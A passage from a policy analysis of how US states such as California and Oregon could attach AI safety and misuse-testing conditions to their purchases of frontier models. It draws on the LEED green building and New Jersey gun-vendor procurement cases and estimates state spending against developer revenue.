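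Oregon could distinguish that case by arguing that California was regulating, while Oregon would only be choosing a supplier. That argument would be weak if the condition singled out military work, because intergovernmental immunity bars states from discriminating against federal contractors. Oregon could avoid the dispute by exempting models that a developer supplies only to federal agencies. The exemption would barely affect Oregon as a buyer, since state employees would never use those models.

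## Green building purchases and the weight of state AI spending

A lawful safety condition may not change any developer's behavior. Public buying has changed private markets before, most clearly in green building, but governments buy a much larger share of construction than of frontier AI. At present spending levels, developers will probably accept conditions on the product that cost little to meet and resist expensive conditions on the whole company.

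### Green buildings in California cities

LEED is a private certification scheme that scores buildings on energy, water, materials and similar features. By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted green building policies, most of which required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private developers in these cities also built more green buildings, even though the rules did not apply to them.

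Cities that adopt these rules tend to be richer and greener already, so a simple comparison with other cities would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and rates of Toyota Prius ownership, which they used as a sign of environmental preferences. They left out seven cities that also imposed green rules on private builders, and the state's four largest cities, which had no good match.

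Between 2001 and 2008, private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification for each year that a policy had been in force. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase, relative to an average of 7.4 private registrations per city over the whole period. Cities bordering an adopter had a 12% increase, which makes it less likely that favorable treatment by permit offices explains the result. When the researchers followed each city before and after its policy, the effect in the adopting cities was positive but too uncertain to rule out chance. The effect was clearer among the neighbors, which were a larger group.

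The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam also rose by about 22%. Simcoe and Toffel think developers had been waiting for trained professionals while the professionals waited for signs of demand, and that city projects gave both a reason to start. The effect was no stronger in cities with greener voters, so publicity for LEED probably does not explain it.

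AI evaluation may have a similar problem. Testers have little reason to hire specialists and build secure facilities until customers ask for their reports, and customers cannot easily ask for reports that nobody produces. If a state required an independent misuse test in every frontier AI contract, testers would have steady work, and a bank or hospital could then ask for the same report.

Simcoe and Toffel caution against extending their findings to markets where the government buys little, where buyers gain few direct benefits, or where the standard is already mature. AI evaluation standards are far from mature, which favors the states, but the other two cautions count against them. Government paid for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Owners of certified buildings could charge 3% to 5% more rent, while the extra design work and paperwork cost only about $30,000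 for a typical project. A developer that passes a misuse test cannot count on a similar premium.

The study also measured registrations, not energy savings. A state could make the equivalent mistake by counting evaluation reports without checking whether the tested models are harder to misuse. Simcoe and Toffel warn that public purchasing can lock a market into a standard that companies designed to head off stricter rules. States would run that risk if they adopted tests that AI developers wrote.

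### New Jersey's questions to gun dealers

New Jersey tried something closer to California's planned vendor certifications. In 2019 Governor Phil Murphy signed *Executive Order No. 83*, which required the state's purchasing division to ask its gun and ammunition suppliers how they prevented theft, illegal sales and purchases on behalf of people barred from owning guns. The division then had to decide "whether and how" to make bidders certify that they followed these practices.

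Brady, a gun control group that supports the order, obtained 376 pages of answers from dealers and banks (Brady 2022). Most dealers described at least satisfactory practices. Some said they did not follow the practices and would not improve, and Brady reports that at least one retailer attacked the questions. In its account of the findings, Brady names no dealer that changed how it sold guns. The state also asked banks about their policies on the gun industry, and Brady says the questions persuaded some banks to adopt new policies.

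Murphy said when he signed the order that he thought many vendors already shared its values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). If he was right, the questions could change little. New Jersey still learned from the answers which suppliers were careless, but that helps only if officials then buy from someone else. California's "attest to and explain" certifications would have the same weakness.

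An earlier campaign asked gun makers for much more. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed to fit locks to all its guns, put "smart gun" technology in newly designed handguns and restrict sales without background checks, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement*. The Clinton administration then said that 28 cities and counties would favor manufacturers that both made safer guns and endorsed a code of conduct, according to Hausman in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*. Seven manufacturers and an industry association responded by suing the federal government, two states' attorneys general and 14 cities (Police Magazine, *Gun industry fights back with lawsuit against feds, two states, 14 cities*, 2000). Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and no other large manufacturer signed.

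Smith & Wesson was also facing lawsuits from cities, so purchasing was only part of the pressure on it. But the boycott illustrates a risk that the LEED study could not detect, because private tenants liked green buildings. Many private gun buyers disliked the safety code, and they mattered more to the company than police departments did. An AI developer that tightened its safeguards for every customer to please a state could likewise lose customers who want fewer refusals.

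### What public buyers pay for frontier models

No state appears to publish a total for its spending on frontier models. Technology budgets are a poor substitute because most of the money goes to staff, networks and older software. California's half-price agreement for Claude sets a price per seat, so its value depends on how many agencies use it.

Universities provide better figures. California State University's agreement with OpenAI is the company's largest in higher education, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The prices in the table come from LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* and UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*.

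| Contract for ChatGPT Edu | Users covered | Price | Per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State, first half of 2025 | 40,000 | $1.9 million | $95 |
| Cal State, July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $30 |
| Cal State, 2026 renewal | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $19 |
| UC Davis, latest renewal | Faculty and staff | Per subscription | $144, down from $240 |

Cal State pays for many people who never log in, since only about 47% of staff and students had activated their accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026). Even so, the university clearly had bargaining power, which it used to get a lower price. At the previous rate, 675,000 users would have cost about $20 million a year, roughly $7 million more than at the new rate. That difference would probably pay for a good deal of independent testing. Cal State's trustees would have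 to decide whether to spend the savings that way, unless the legislature required it.

### State purchases as a share of revenue

Anthropic's filing to go public gives unusually firm figures for a frontier developer. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Doubling that gives $32.6 billion a year. This is probably too low, because Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put the annual rate at $47 billion by late May, although it noted that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some rivals.

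If California bought subscriptions for 250,000 employees, roughly its whole civil service, at UC Davis's price of $144 each, it would spend $36 million a year. A university contract the size of Cal State's would bring the total to $49 million. Suppose also that all of it went to Anthropic, although the state would almost certainly divide its purchases among several developers.

California has about 12% of the country's population. A group of states with four times as many people, nearly half of all Americans, would spend $196 million under the same assumptions. The last two rows of the table assume that state spending grows tenfold because AI agents take over much of the states' office work.

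| Buyer | Purchases per year | Share of $32.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California | $49 million | 0.15% |
| Group of states four times its size | $196 million | 0.6% |
| California, with heavy use of agents | $490 million | 1.5% |
| The group, with heavy use of agents | $1.96 billion | 6% |

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in about $90 million a day, so California's $49 million would be about 13 hours of revenue. The state would still be a valued customer, since only about 250 customers brought in $10 million or more in the twelve months through September. A sales team would work hard to keep such a customer, but the company would not redesign its research program for it.

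Whether a developer accepts a condition therefore depends more on its cost than on its subject. Anthropic would have little reason to lose a $49 million customer over a misuse test that cost $1 million. But if a company-wide condition delayed a new model and reduced revenue by 8% for one week, it would cost the company more than California paid in a year.

On these figures, exclusion rules look like a strong financial deterrent, though they look weaker in court. Under SB 53, a developer that hides a safety incident faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. If California bought all its AI from that developer, a three-year exclusion would lose the developer $147 million. Even if the state bought only a tenth of its AI from the developer, the loss would be far larger than the maximum fine for one violation.

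A state can also offer a developer a long-term commitment, which is worth more than the amount of spending suggests. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and much of the revenue came without long-term commitments, while its contracts for computing power can run for years. A state that promised to buy for three years could reasonably ask for better safety terms in return. It would lose some freedom to switch, so it should keep a right to leave if a new model fails its test. Cal State can cancel its renewed contract each year, so at least one developer has accepted an exit clause.

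Joint purchasing would help most if the states asked for the same thing. NASPO ValuePoint could put one evaluation clause in a master agreement, and each state could adopt it in its addendum. Negotiation would be slower, and the clause would probably be weaker, because the least demanding state has to agree to it. Some states may also use their purchasing to oppose such conditions. While New Jersey was pressing gun vendors on safety, Texas and Louisiana cut back their dealings with companies they considered unfriendly to gun makers (Fox, 2022, *Brady Campaign issues report lauding impacts of Executive Order 83*). A state that wanted unrestricted models could offset some of the pressure from Oregon.

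### Resellers and AI inside other software

A state that buys through a reseller needs a written commitment from the developer too. Small resellers will find it hard to get one, so the state may get fewer bidders and higher prices. It would be cheaper for each developer to sign once with NASPO ValuePoint and let every reseller rely on the same document. Neither approach works for an open-weight model, because a department can download and run it without dealing with the developer, so the state would have to commission that test itself.

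A similar gap arises when a department buys software that contains a frontier model. The department may think it is buying a help desk system, and the software company may later replace the model without telling the department. California's AI assistant, Poppy, uses models such as Claude to draft documents and research policy, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*. Testing one of those models would provide little evidence about the others.

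The contract can require the vendor to name every model its product uses, give notice before changing one, and keep new AI features off until the agency approves them. This will delay useful updates, including some security fixes, so the clause needs an exception for urgent repairs. Small software companies also cannot require a frontier developer to have its model tested, so the state could accept one evaluation of the underlying model for every product built on it.

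### Checking what a vendor says

A state can easily collect a signed statement from a vendor, but New Jersey's experience suggests that vendors may sign one with little effort. The state can instead ask for the test report, reserve a right to check it, and approve the evaluator, perhaps from the independent verification organizations that California will recognize. Someone then has to pay for expert staff, computing time and secure access to the model.

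Liability adds to that cost. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators already expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. A developer will try to recover such costs in its prices. States can reduce the expense by sharing a report, if the contract lets them show it to one another in confidence.

A state gains more from testing a model for faults before its employees use it than from a developer's promise to pay damages. Anthropic warns investors that courts may not uphold contractual limits on liability for what AI agents do, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. If courts reject those limits, that would somewhat help a state that suffers a loss, but there may not be enough money to collect.

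### When no developer will bid

Broadband providers kept bidding when states added net neutrality terms, but most already claimed to follow those terms. Frontier developers may be less willing to accept a condition that is expensive to meet. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth up to $100 million a year, about twice the California estimate. Although the Pentagon wanted fewer safeguards and a state would want more, the episode leaves little doubt that a developer can afford to refuse a government's terms.

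A shortage of computing power makes it even easier for developers to refuse a state's conditions. Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud companies would sell it, and a developer in that position can serve other customers with the capacity a state would have used.

Officials can lower the risk by publishing a draft condition and asking developers which parts they would accept, though this takes a few months and lets developers argue for something weaker. If the state awards points for an evaluation instead of requiring one, it may buy an untested model because it is cheaper. It could limit that risk by still requiring an evaluation for AI agents with access to sensitive records. If nobody bids for the agent contract, the state goes without that product for a while, which may be the right result if no developer will let anyone test it.

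### Finding the AI a state already uses

A department cannot apply a safety condition to a system that nobody has identified as AI. In January 2025, California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems listed no systems. By then, the state corrections department had used COMPAS, a tool that assesses prisoners' needs and risks, for about a decade, and the employment department had a fraud detection system that had paused benefits for 600,000 people in 2020.

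The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, including both of these. The department surveyed 182 agencies, and this time it met with those that reported a system to question them. Six more agencies first reported high-risk systems but then decided that theirs did not qualify. Each agency decides for itself whether its systems qualify, so the true number could well be higher.

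Even a complete inventory would not help much with frontier models. It covers systems that assist or replace human decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and criminal justice, and it leaves out both Poppy and Cal State's ChatGPT contract. The University of California and the courts do not have to report.

Vendors could fill part of the gap if contracts required each supplier to report every year which AI models its products use and which agencies have them switched on, and allowed the state to withhold payment until the report arrives. Vendors usually have this information already, though state staff would need time to combine hundreds of reports and resolve contradictions. The reports would still miss employees who paste state records into a free chatbot from a personal account. To find and reduce this use, the state would have to monitor its networks and give staff an approved tool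 good enough that they don't turn to others.
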